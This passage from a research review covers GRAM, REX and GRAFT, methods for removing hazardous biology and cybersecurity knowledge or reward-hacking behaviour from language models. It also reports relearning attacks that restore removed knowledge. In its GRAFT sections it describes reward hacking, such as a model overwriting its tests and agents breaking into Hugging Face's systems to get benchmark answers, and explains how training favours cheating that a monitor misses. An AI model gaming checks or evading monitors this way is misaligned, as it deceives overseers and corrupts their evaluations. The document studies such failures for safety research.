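On the same stories, raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved performance on the kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, because the core also learned from them. But it also raised performance on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. The developer therefore has to trade better performance on the kept topics against more complete removal of the others. The main story experiment used a spread of 0.3.

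Core robustness works best at settings in the middle of its range. At 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never trained on general stories. At settings from 0.4 to 0.8, it scored about 0.93 either way. At 1, some module was active in every batch, so the core came to depend on the modules, and the score with all modules off dropped to 0.79.

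GRAM also worked with up to 20 removable topics. Kept topics stayed at about 0.9, while removed topics scored between 0.65 and 0.74, with the removed topics' scores rising slightly as the number of topics grew. In this test, the topics together always made up 20% of the training text, so each module had less text to learn from when there were more topics.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

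For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of educational web text, computer code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialized code such as a company's private programs. The general data included papers in the same format as those on the removable subjects, so a model couldn't score badly on virology just because it hadn't been trained on any scientific papers.

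Each module was a tenth as wide as the core. The auxiliary spread was 0.5, core robustness was 0.2, and the auxiliary factor was 4 for Lisp and 3 for the other subjects.

The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt. Filtering again used five separately trained models. For LoRA, they trained a core model on general data only, froze it, and trained one LoRA adapter for each subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its probabilities as evenly as possible over all tokens when it processes forget data.

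The last column gives the scores after a relearning test, in which the researchers fine-tuned each model on the subjects it was supposed to lack. Roland and colleagues report these averages over five configurations, one with no removable subject and four with one subject each:

| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
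| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed the subjects almost as well as filtering, with a fifth of the training computation. It recovered slightly more during relearning (0.09, compared with 0.05 for filtering and LoRA). MaxEnt had the lowest average score on the removed subjects before relearning and by far the highest afterward, so it had mainly hidden the knowledge.

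The relearning test was small. For each removed subject, the researchers used 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the original training data on that subject. They trained on these passages up to 200 times and kept the best result. By comparison, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Roland and colleagues say their test represents a limited attacker, and they expect that more data or computation would partly restore the knowledge, even in filtered models.

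The averages also hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, Roland and colleagues found that GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Leakage into the core is not the main cause, since the LoRA system's core had never trained on any of the removable data and still scored 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72. The general data apparently taught the models much of what they needed to predict cybersecurity papers. Texts were also labeled by source rather than content, so a web page about computer security counted as general text. Lisp was easy to remove because the researchers had taken it out of the general code and a niche programming language has little in common with ordinary text.

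Roland and colleagues also looked at where the loss rose within single sentences after removal. In a sentence on nuclear fission, it rose mainly on words such as "fission" and "scission" and barely changed on ordinary words. The examples were hand-picked, but they suggest that removal didn't produce the broken language seen in the forest-story model of Cloud and colleagues.

A module can be partly on. When the researchers multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on its subject rose steadily with that number, while performance on general text stayed the same. A company could in principle give some users partial access to a subject, but it would have to test what the model can do with, for example, its virology module half active.

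### LoRA adapters as a rival

LoRA performs as well as GRAM in the main test. When the labels are accurate, removing a capability with LoRA is also easier to trust, because deleting the adapter leaves only the frozen core, which never trained on the subject. In GRAM, half of the batches on each removable subject also trained the core. In an early abstract, Roland and colleagues called GRAM a gradient-routed mixture of experts and stated that it preserved capabilities better than LoRA. They do not make this general claim in the July version.

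The test may still favor LoRA, because each adapter had to learn from only 40 million tokens, and Roland and colleagues warn that adapters may fall behind when there is much more to learn. The way a module is trained seems to matter more than the kind of module. The results hardly changed when the researchers gave 100-million-parameter GRAM models LoRA adapters instead of MLP modules, or when they trained small MLPs by the LoRA procedure.

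GRAM was better at combining subjects. Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules at once, which had never happened in training:

| Tested on | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | LoRA, virology on | LoRA, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The LoRA adapters interfered with one another, perhaps because each had learned to correct the core by itself. GRAM's core, by contrast, had trained with different modules, though never more than one at a time. Roland and colleagues say they don't yet have a clear explanation.

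Four modules allow sixteen configurations, and the published results cover six of them: all modules off, each module on by itself, and all four on. The good result with all four on suggests that pairs and triples would also work, but general performance fell somewhat, and a company might want dozens of modules.

### Missing labels

GRAM also has an advantage over LoRA when some of the hazardous text is unlabeled. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels at random and trained models with 400 million parameters. For filtering and the LoRA core, they treated all unlabeled text as general. For GRAM, they ran and updated the core and all four modules on unlabeled text, relying on absorption to make the virology module learn most of the virology. To get good results, they also had to shrink the modules from 10% of the width of an ordinary MLP to 1.25%.

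With all modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two scored 0.99. These results agree with those of Shilov and colleagues on a bilingual model, and extend them to realistic subjects that make up only 1% of the data.

However, GRAM's advantage shrank after relearning. Roland and colleagues report that GRAM rose to 0.76, while filtering stayed at 0.85 and LoRA at 0.86. With the other methods, the model had already learned from about 10 million unlabeled tokens on each subject, so another half a million added almost nothing. In the scaling experiments, a fully filtered model of the same size rose just as much as GRAM, from 0.50 to 0.66, so GRAM's rise is not a sign of poor removal. But an attacker with a small dataset could still undo more than half of GRAM's advantage over filtering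 with incomplete labels.

Labels missing at random are also easier to handle than those missing in practice. A classifier tends to miss unusual cases, such as a virus protocol in a forum discussion, and these may be the least similar to the labeled papers the module specialized on. Roland and colleagues list data-dependent label errors as a topic for future work.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

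Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes. They increased the training data with the size of the model, so that the largest trained on about 100 billion tokens, and kept the removable subjects at 1% of that. In these tests the virology module was on and the other three were off. Roland and colleagues report the following averages for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, with only one run at each of the two largest sizes:

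| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after relearning | GRAM, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM and LoRA both stayed close to filtering at every model size. This is the most useful result for a developer because it suggests that GRAM could match filtering in larger models too. Performance on the removed subjects fell further behind the baseline as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general language, while large ones learn more subject-specific knowledge that general text can't supply.

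But the ratios compare each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues warn that, in absolute terms, the larger models are still better than the smaller ones at the subjects removed from them. A ratio of 0.42 at 5 billion parameters means that the reduced model does as well on those subjects as an ordinary model of the same size trained on about 42 billion tokens. The reduced 50-million-parameter model only matches an ordinary model of its size trained on less than a billion tokens. Whether a model could help someone make a weapon depends on its absolute ability rather than on the ratio.

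The improvement in the relearning test also comes partly from the test's design. The attacker always had half a million tokens per subject, which was about a fifth of the original training data on a subject for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes bypassing the protection as relatively more difficult and expensive at larger sizes, but the experiment shows only that a fixed amount of data recovers less of the capability in larger models. The researchers did not measure how much data an attacker would need at each size.

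GRAM's score on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep, rose from 1.02 at 2 billion parameters to 1.51 at 5 billion. Taken literally, the largest model was as good at virology as the baseline would have been after 50% more training. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they grouped the data. Training programs often split a large batch into small parts and add up their gradients before updating the weights. In the smaller GRAM models, every part of a batch had to come from the same kind of data and update the same weights, which made the modules learn less. The researchers had compensated by showing the model the removable subjects three or four times as often.

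At 5 billion parameters, they solved the problem by mixing different kinds of data within each batch, but they forgot to reduce the extra repetition. A test at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. With no extra repetition, mixing the data raised GRAM's score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed its score on removed subjects. The old grouping also hurt an ordinary model, which scored 0.76 on the kept subjects, so it may partly explain why filtering scored only 0.82 on kept subjects in the 800-million-parameter test.

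### Access control by capability

Companies now restrict dangerous uses mainly by training models to refuse, using classifiers to block requests and answers, and vetting customers. Refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model and also block legitimate work. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because too many harmless requests were triggering them. It continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Vetting usually applies to whole models, so a customer gets either everything a strong model can do or a weaker model for every task.

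*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and allowing an answer only if the user has verified credentials for its category. It also suggests using gradient routing to train small modules that detect risky content. GRAM instead restricts the model's knowledge. A hospital's version could include virology and leave out cybersecurity, following the security principle that people should have only the permissions their work requires. With either system, someone would still need to decide which subjects are risky and who qualifies for access to them.

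For downloadable models, the developer would delete the modules before release. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position on such models. According to AE Studio, he named this research on modular training among the "promising methods" for making them safer. Anthropic later noted in a correction that its own post should have described the research as a collaboration with AE Studio.

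Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive and one of the researchers, calls refusals "safety theater" in an op-ed summarized in AE Studio's newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*. He argues that the United States should build the most capable open model with the dangerous abilities removed. The newsletter adds that a GRAM model behaved as if it had never learned the dangerous information and held up when attackers tried to restore it. That is a fair description of how it compared with filtering, but the attackers had half a million tokens, and someone who downloads a model can use far more data. Even filtered models also kept much of their ability to predict cybersecurity text.

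Roland and colleagues acknowledge that entanglement limits this approach however well GRAM works. Their experiments measured only how well the models predict text, so they don't show how cleanly virology can be separated from general biology. A model might predict virology papers poorly and still answer a crucial question, or predict them fairly well without being able to plan an experiment.

Nobody has yet tested GRAM on a model that follows instructions. Companies turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on conversations and rewarding good answers. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this training would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the conversations include virology and the core can learn from them, some of the knowledge could move into the core. If the developer keeps the modules off during this training, the assistant may not use them well when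 they are later switched on.

The engineering is another obstacle. Developers would have to label their data, keep separate optimizers for the core and every module, and make sure each gradient reaches only the intended weights. The mistake with the 5-billion-parameter model shows how easily a detail of the training program can change the result. Developers must also choose the subjects before pretraining, so GRAM can't isolate a danger they recognize only afterward. Roland and colleagues expect that leading developers may prefer to avoid this complexity.

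### Models that can work out what they lack

In a discussion of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, one reader asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can keep learning after release and rederive any missing knowledge. The objection applies equally to data filtering. The reply was deliberately limited to the case discussed earlier, in which someone puts virology text in the prompt.

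A model that continues to update its weights could relearn a subject permanently. A company could guard against this by labeling the new data and routing it to the same modules, as it did in pretraining, but it would have to keep doing so as long as the model kept learning. It would have no control over how a downloaded model was trained.

Whether a model can work out the removed knowledge by reasoning depends more on the subject. A strong programmer can find a new kind of software flaw by studying the code, and a model without its cybersecurity module might do the same using general programming skill. Finding out which mutations help a virus spread largely requires experiments, so a model can't do it just by thinking longer, though it may be able to narrow down the possibilities. Removal is therefore more promising for knowledge that comes from experiments than for skills that follow from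 general ability.

The scaling results measure how well models of up to 5 billion parameters predict the next token, so they can't show what a much larger model could work out over hours of reasoning with access to tools. But if larger models remain better than smaller ones in absolute terms at the subjects removed from them, they would also start that reasoning with more knowledge of those subjects.

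In July 2026, Anthropic said that GRAM had not been applied to any of its production models and added, "we're not sure it ever will be." As of early December, no AI company had announced using the method in a released model.

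## REX: moving hazardous knowledge into new experts of a finished model

REX (relocating into removable experts) moves hazardous knowledge into new experts of a mixture-of-experts model and then deletes those experts. Unlike GRAM, it works on a finished model. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory presented the method in October 2026. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested it on three models with 26 to 35 billion parameters, at least five times as many as the largest GRAM model.

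### Knowledge that is already spread out

A mask applied during pretraining can keep hazardous knowledge out of most of the network. In a finished model, that knowledge is already spread across the attention heads, the other shared weights, and the experts, which rarely specialize by subject.

To move hazardous knowledge into new weights, the developer has to store it there and also remove it from the old weights. Adding new weights and masking gradients would not be enough. Suppose the right output is 1 and an old weight already supplies all of it. If the developer adds a new weight at 0 and lets hazardous examples update only that weight, it stays at 0 because the model makes no error on those examples. Deleting the new weight later therefore removes nothing.

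### How REX works

One of the test models was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token, according to KerasHub, a library of ready-made models. Each of its 40 layers has 256 experts, of which the router picks eight per token, and one shared expert that processes every token. REX changes such a model as follows:

1. In each layer, count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. Select the eight experts with the largest difference.
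2. Copy these eight experts and their rows in the router, and add the copies as new experts. Weaken the originals by scaling them down to between 30% and 70%.
3. Train the experts and the router on both kinds of text, with masks and two extra losses that push the new and original experts apart.
4. Delete the new experts from the model, but keep them in storage.
5. Apply RMU to the remaining model to suppress hazardous knowledge that the deletion missed. The result is the public base model.
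6. Put the new experts back, train the whole model to follow instructions, and delete them again before release.

The first step uses the difference between how often the router picks an expert for hazardous tokens and for general ones, because the router picks some experts often on all text. An expert picked for 20% of hazardous tokens and 3% of general ones is much more specific to the hazardous subject than one picked for 60% and 58%. The second step scales down the original experts so that they don't compete with their copies for the same tokens. Setting them to zero would severely damage the model's general abilities.

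During the third step, hazardous text can update only the new experts and general text only the original ones, much as in selective gradient masking. Both kinds of text update the router, while the attention heads, embeddings and shared expert stay frozen. On general text, the training program also sets the new experts' router scores to minus infinity before the router picks its top eight, so the original experts learn to handle general text without them. The original experts get no further training on hazardous text, so the hazardous knowledge stored in them should fade. REX deliberately uses this catastrophic forgetting, which elastic weight consolidation was designed to prevent.

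The mask applies only during this training. Afterward, the router has to keep the two kinds of text apart without it, and the two extra losses train it to do so. The mass loss concerns the new experts' share of the total weight that the router gives to the chosen experts:

on hazardous text: max(0, 0.75 − share)

on general text: max(0, share − 0.02)

These are the values for Qwen3.5, and the developer multiplies each penalty by a chosen strength. A small share does not guarantee that the router never picks a new expert, so the rank loss acts on the selection itself:

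rank loss on general text = max(0, 0.1 − (s₈ − h))

Here s₈ is the eighth-highest score among the original experts and h is the highest score among the new ones. If s₈ is 1.00 and h is 0.95, the loss is 0.05. It reaches zero when h falls to 0.90, where the new expert is outside the top eight by a margin of 0.10.

Jin and colleagues used the WMDP forget sets for biology and cybersecurity as hazardous text and educational web pages as general text. For biology on Qwen3.5, the third step took 273 million tokens, far fewer than pretraining uses. The new experts' share on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%, depending on the model. Their share on cybersecurity text reached only 35–47%, and the forget set there is much smaller. Their share on general text was lower, but in one model it was still 20%, ten times the intended ceiling.

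The word "relocating" is somewhat misleading for four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology on Qwen3.5. In these, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero during the third step, so those experts remained copies of the originals with a little random noise. Training changed the router, which learned to send hazardous text to the copies, and the original experts, which trained on general text.

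### Scores with and without the new experts

The other two models were Intern-S2, with 35 billion parameters, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They are not three independent tests, because Intern-S2 is a version of Qwen3.5 with further pretraining, according to the model card of InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*. Jin and colleagues report these scores for the base models, in percent:

| Subject and model | WMDP, original | WMDP, new experts on | WMDP, deleted | MMLU, original | MMLU, new experts on | MMLU, deleted |
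|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 71.9 |

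On Qwen3.5, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by only 2.9. These drops don't include the damage done before the deletion, and the public base model scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original Qwen3.5. The worst side effect was on Gemma 4, where removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered the score on grade-school math problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, although instruction training later brought it back to 69.9%.

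All the biology scores after deletion are below the 46% that a model can get by always choosing the longest answer, so they are weak evidence of how much knowledge is left.

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine post-hoc unlearning methods, excluding any that ruined the model's general abilities. Before instruction training, REX had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six cases and was never more than 5 points above the best alternative. With RMU, for example, Qwen3.5 scored 44.1% on WMDP biology and 82.4% on MMLU, while with REX it scored 32.4% and 77.2%. The case for REX over ordinary unlearning is therefore fairly weak at this stage.

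### How much the deletion contributes

To check that the new experts held the knowledge, Jin and colleagues deleted experts from the Intern-S2 biology model before the RMU cleanup. The model scored 79.4% on biology with all its experts. Deleting the eight new experts lowered the score to 64.3%, while deleting eight randomly chosen original experts from each layer lowered it only to 78.9%, averaged over five random selections. MMLU scores were about the same after both kinds of deletion.

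The control shows that removing just any eight experts does not have the same effect. But it is a weak control, because eight random experts out of 256 handle little of the biology text, while the router had learned to send most of it to the new experts. A stronger control would be to delete the eight source experts from the original model, without REX's training. Jin and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how much their training adds beyond choosing the right experts.

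More importantly, a model that scores 64.3% still knows a lot of biology. The cleanup produced most of the remaining drop. Jin and colleagues tested the two steps separately by also applying the same RMU cleanup directly to the original models:

| WMDP score | Original | Deletion only | Cleanup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
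| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6 | 43.2 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9 | 45.1 | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8 | 48.1 | 30.9 | 29.4 |

In every case, the cleanup alone lowered the score more than the deletion alone. On Intern-S2, RMU alone lowered the biology score to 33.3%, and the other steps of REX lowered it by only another 3.7 points. For cybersecurity on Gemma 4, deleting the new experts before the cleanup lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

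This changes the meaning of the 48.4-point gap on Qwen3.5. Jin and colleagues argue that the knowledge must be stored in the new experts because reattaching them raises the score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But before the cleanup, deleting the same experts lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%, so the rest of the model could still answer many of the questions. The cleanup then scrambled that remaining model's activations on biology text by changing weights in three early layers. With the new experts attached, most biology tokens probably bypass the scrambled experts, so the model can again use knowledge stored outside the new experts. The gap would then measure both the knowledge stored in the new experts and how well they bypass the cleanup's effects.

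Some of the drop from deletion may also come from the router. *GRIP* (2026) describes how unlearning in a mixture of experts can leave knowledge intact but redirect queries away from the experts that hold it. In REX, the weakened source experts stay in the public model. On Qwen3.5, their router rows learned 40 times as fast as the experts did, so after the deletion, biology text may no longer reach the experts best suited to it. Restoring the old router rows would test this, but Jin and colleagues don't report trying it.

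Tests on Intern-S2 compared the complete third step with versions that left parts out. After deletion, the biology score was 64.3% with the complete method, 65.9% without the mask before expert selection, 70.2% without the routing losses, and 68.4% with gradient masking alone. The complete method worked best, since it gave the lowest score, but the differences are small and come from runs with a single random seed. The mask seems to help only in combination with the routing losses, because adding it to gradient masking alone raised the score from 68.4% to 70.2%.

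### Fine-tuning before and after deletion

Jin and colleagues want a public model to stay safe when people fine-tune it, as they routinely do with downloadable models. Their main test used 250 million tokens of instructions and answers for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the REX model with the new experts attached and then deleted those experts, but fine-tuned the unlearning baselines directly. On Qwen3.5, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% for REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% for RMU. Based on this test, they describe REX as the only method that keeps the knowledge removed after later fine-tuning.

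That is a test of training by the developer. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the new experts, so they can only fine-tune what remains. Jin and colleagues did run this test on the public base models, but they present it as an ablation:

| WMDP score | Public base model | Fine-tuned with new experts, then deleted | Fine-tuned after deletion | RMU cleanup only, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
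| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 78.8 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 81.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 71.5 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 35.9 | 44.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 37.6 |

Fine-tuning after the deletion reversed between half and two-thirds of the drop in the biology scores. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores returned almost exactly to their levels after deletion but before the cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid the cleanup but not the deletion. On Gemma 4 and in cybersecurity, part of the cleanup seems to have survived.

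The deletion therefore has a real and fairly durable effect. After the same fine-tuning, the REX models scored about 16 points lower on biology than models that had received only the cleanup. But they still scored 63%, which is much closer to the original model's 83% than to guessing. The score after fine-tuning is the relevant one for a model that anyone can download.

Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science parts of the fine-tuning data, so the training can't have taught the models much biology. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) judges unlearning by the standard that harmless data should not bring back forgotten content in a model retrained without that content. By that standard, much of the hazardous knowledge was still in the public base models. General repair probably doesn't explain the higher scores. Relearning raised one badly damaged model's general accuracy from 26%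 to 55% in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), but the public Qwen3.5 model's MMLU score rose only from 77.2% to 79.4%.

An attacker would fine-tune on hazardous data. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes tests that fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless instructions and on data that included forget examples. The models recovered more knowledge when the share of forget examples was larger. Jin and colleagues didn't run this kind of test. They also didn't fine-tune the final public model, which had already been through instruction training, so its resistance to further training is unknown.

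REX does better as a tool for developers, who can keep the new experts attached during their own training. But the comparison with the baselines favors REX, because developers could also apply RMU after instruction training instead of before it. On the original models, RMU lowered the biology scores to 41.6%, 33.3% and 48.5%, which are close to REX's final scores on Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 and much lower than its final score on Intern-S2. A fair comparison would include RMU applied after instruction training, although it might work differently on instruction-trained models, and later fine-tuning by users would probably reverse most of its effect.

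Jin and colleagues say that reattaching the experts helps because the router sends them text related to the hazardous subject. Gradients from that text then update the new experts, and deleting these experts removes what they learned. However, data without life sciences should contain little such text. Reattaching may also help because the model already handles biology-related text well with the new experts attached. Fine-tuning would then have little error to correct and would leave the scrambled weights mostly as they are.

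This would fit the weak result on Intern-S2, where fine-tuning raised the public model's biology score from 29.6% to 55.0% even though the new experts were attached during training. Before fine-tuning, reattaching the experts had restored the complete model's score only to 61.9%, far below the original 83.4%. This left more damage for fine-tuning to repair, and the complete model's score rose to 78.6%. Jin and colleagues did not test this explanation. The public model's final score was still about 20 points below that of the best baseline after the same training.

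The Safin Team at the same laboratory repeated the comparison in *Safin-1.5* (2026), using another model with 35 billion parameters. They added 16 new experts per layer to hold both biology and cybersecurity knowledge, so a single deletion removed both. Fine-tuning with the new experts attached raised the public model's biology score from 36.2% to 40.8%, while fine-tuning it directly raised the score to 64.0%. The cybersecurity score rose from 29.5% to 32.5% with the experts attached and to 41.8% without them. After a round of safety training with the experts attached, the biology score was 43.7% and the cybersecurity score was 33.2%. These results further support reattaching the experts whenever the developer updates the model. They also confirm that someone without the experts can recover much of the biology score with ordinary fine-tuning.

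### Losses in neighboring subjects

The small drops in MMLU hide large losses in a few subjects. Jin and colleagues separated the ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions, from the rest. For cybersecurity, they separated the four computer-science subjects, which make up only 3%. These are the scores in the neighboring subjects:

| Subject removed and model | Original | Public base model | After instruction training |
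|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 66.5 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 81.8 | 58.5 | 65.3 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 87.4 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 69.7 | 47.3 | 59.2 |

In the other subjects, the public base models lost less than 3 points. The damage is fairly well contained, but it affects people with legitimate uses for the model, such as medical students and programmers. After instruction training, a public version of Qwen3.5 without the biology experts answers about 73% of biology and health questions correctly, compared with 87% for the original.

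On Intern-S2, the RMU cleanup alone left the score in biology and health at 85.8%, only 2.9 points below the original. Jin and colleagues interpret this to mean that RMU suppresses answers to the hazardous questions, while deletion removes the knowledge behind them. The fine-tuning results partly support this, since the effect of deletion lasted longer. But the same figures show that REX doesn't separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology very precisely. The general training data was educational web text, not a collection of harmless biology, so the original experts may have had too little training on neighboring subjects to retain them. Adding more harmless biology might reduce the loss, but it could also help those experts retain some of the hazardous knowledge.

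## GRAFT: confining reward hacking to weights that are later deleted

Most of the removal methods so far target knowledge, but a developer may also want to remove a behavior, such as cheating on the tests that check a model's code. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning) for this purpose in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The model can still learn to cheat during training, but GRAFT steers the cheating into extra weights, which the developer deletes before release.

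### Penalties and blind spots

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. A reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting flaws in the training environment to get a high reward without doing what people intended. For example, a coding model might overwrite the tests for its own program. The paper also cites an incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Reward hacking is one suggested explanation for that incident.

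One way to discourage cheating is to add a monitor, a program or second model that checks each attempt, and to subtract a penalty from the reward when it detects cheating. The reward then depends on what the monitor detects, so training can favor cheating that it misses. Suppose a solution that passes the tests earns 1, and the penalty is 2. The model can solve the task honestly 60% of the time, and it can also cheat in two ways that always pass. If the monitor always catches one way and never catches the other, the average reward is 0.6 for honest work, −1 for the cheating it catches and 1 for the cheating it misses.

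A less accurate monitor could work better if its errors were random. If it caught 70% of each kind of cheating, either kind would earn an average reward of −0.4, and honest work would earn the most. Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 4-billion-parameter model. When they penalized whatever a realistic monitor flagged, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors worked at least as well, although they were no more accurate at the start.

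### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues used incomplete labels differently in their 2024 gridworld game. An agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid that contains a diamond and a ghost, and it should go to the diamond. In each game, a random draw decides whether each of these two squares is under oversight. If the agent reaches a square without oversight, the training program can detect that it reached one of the two, but not which one. The agent can see which squares are under oversight.

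In a comparison run, the agent received a reward of -1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other target. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to other ghosts whenever they were closer than the diamond.

For gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for reaching either target, so it gained nothing by treating the two differently. The network had a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the training program could identify which target the agent had reached, it updated only the matching expert and the gate, which learned to favor that expert. In all other games, the whole network was trained normally. After training, they set the gate to use only the diamond expert.

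This agent did better than the alternatives with oversight of only 1% of the target squares. At 5%, it performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight. It almost never headed for a ghost alone, though it would still walk into one on the shortest path to the diamond. The experts specialized reliably only with both the routing and the gate. The experiment shows that labels too sparse to work as rewards can still be enough to sort behavior into separate parts of a network, but it provides little evidence about language models because the network had only 273,000 parameters.

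### Two adapters beside a frozen model

GRAFT starts from a finished language model and freezes its weights. Each layer gets two small MLP adapters beside its existing MLP:

output = MLP(x) + retain(x) + forget(x)

The two adapters are the same size and together add about 0.7% to the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model. Training treats three kinds of attempt differently:

| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Adapters that learn |
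|---|---|---|
| Not flagged by the monitor | Both | Both |
| Flagged by the monitor | Both | Forget only, with its gradient doubled |
| On a separate anchor task | Retain only | Retain only |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The monitor never changes the reward on the main task, so the model gets no more reward for undetected cheating than for detected cheating.

The doubling is needed to keep the monitor from acting as a penalty. A flagged attempt trains one adapter instead of two, so without the doubling it would have about half the effect on the model's behavior, and the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones.

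Ward and colleagues also had to adjust how training compares attempts. They use GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each problem. Attempts that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Suppose that in a group of four, two flagged hacks and one honest solution earn 1 each, and one failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest solution is 0.25 above it and the failure 0.75 below. The retain adapter is trained only on these two attempts, so on balance its updates would make whatever the model had done less likely. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average, which falls to 0.5. The honest solution is then 0.5 above the average and the failure 0.5 below.

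The anchor task trains the model in the form the developer will release. Ideally, it resembles the main task but offers no way to cheat. Without the anchor task, nothing in training would directly test whether the retain adapter works alone.

Ward and colleagues chose MLP adapters because LoRA adapters separated the behavior less well. Two LoRA adapters change the same weight matrix, so they get similar gradients from unflagged attempts and tend to become alike, while MLP adapters have their own neurons. In GRAM, the type of module made little difference, perhaps because two modules never learned from the same labeled batch.

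### Cheating at arithmetic

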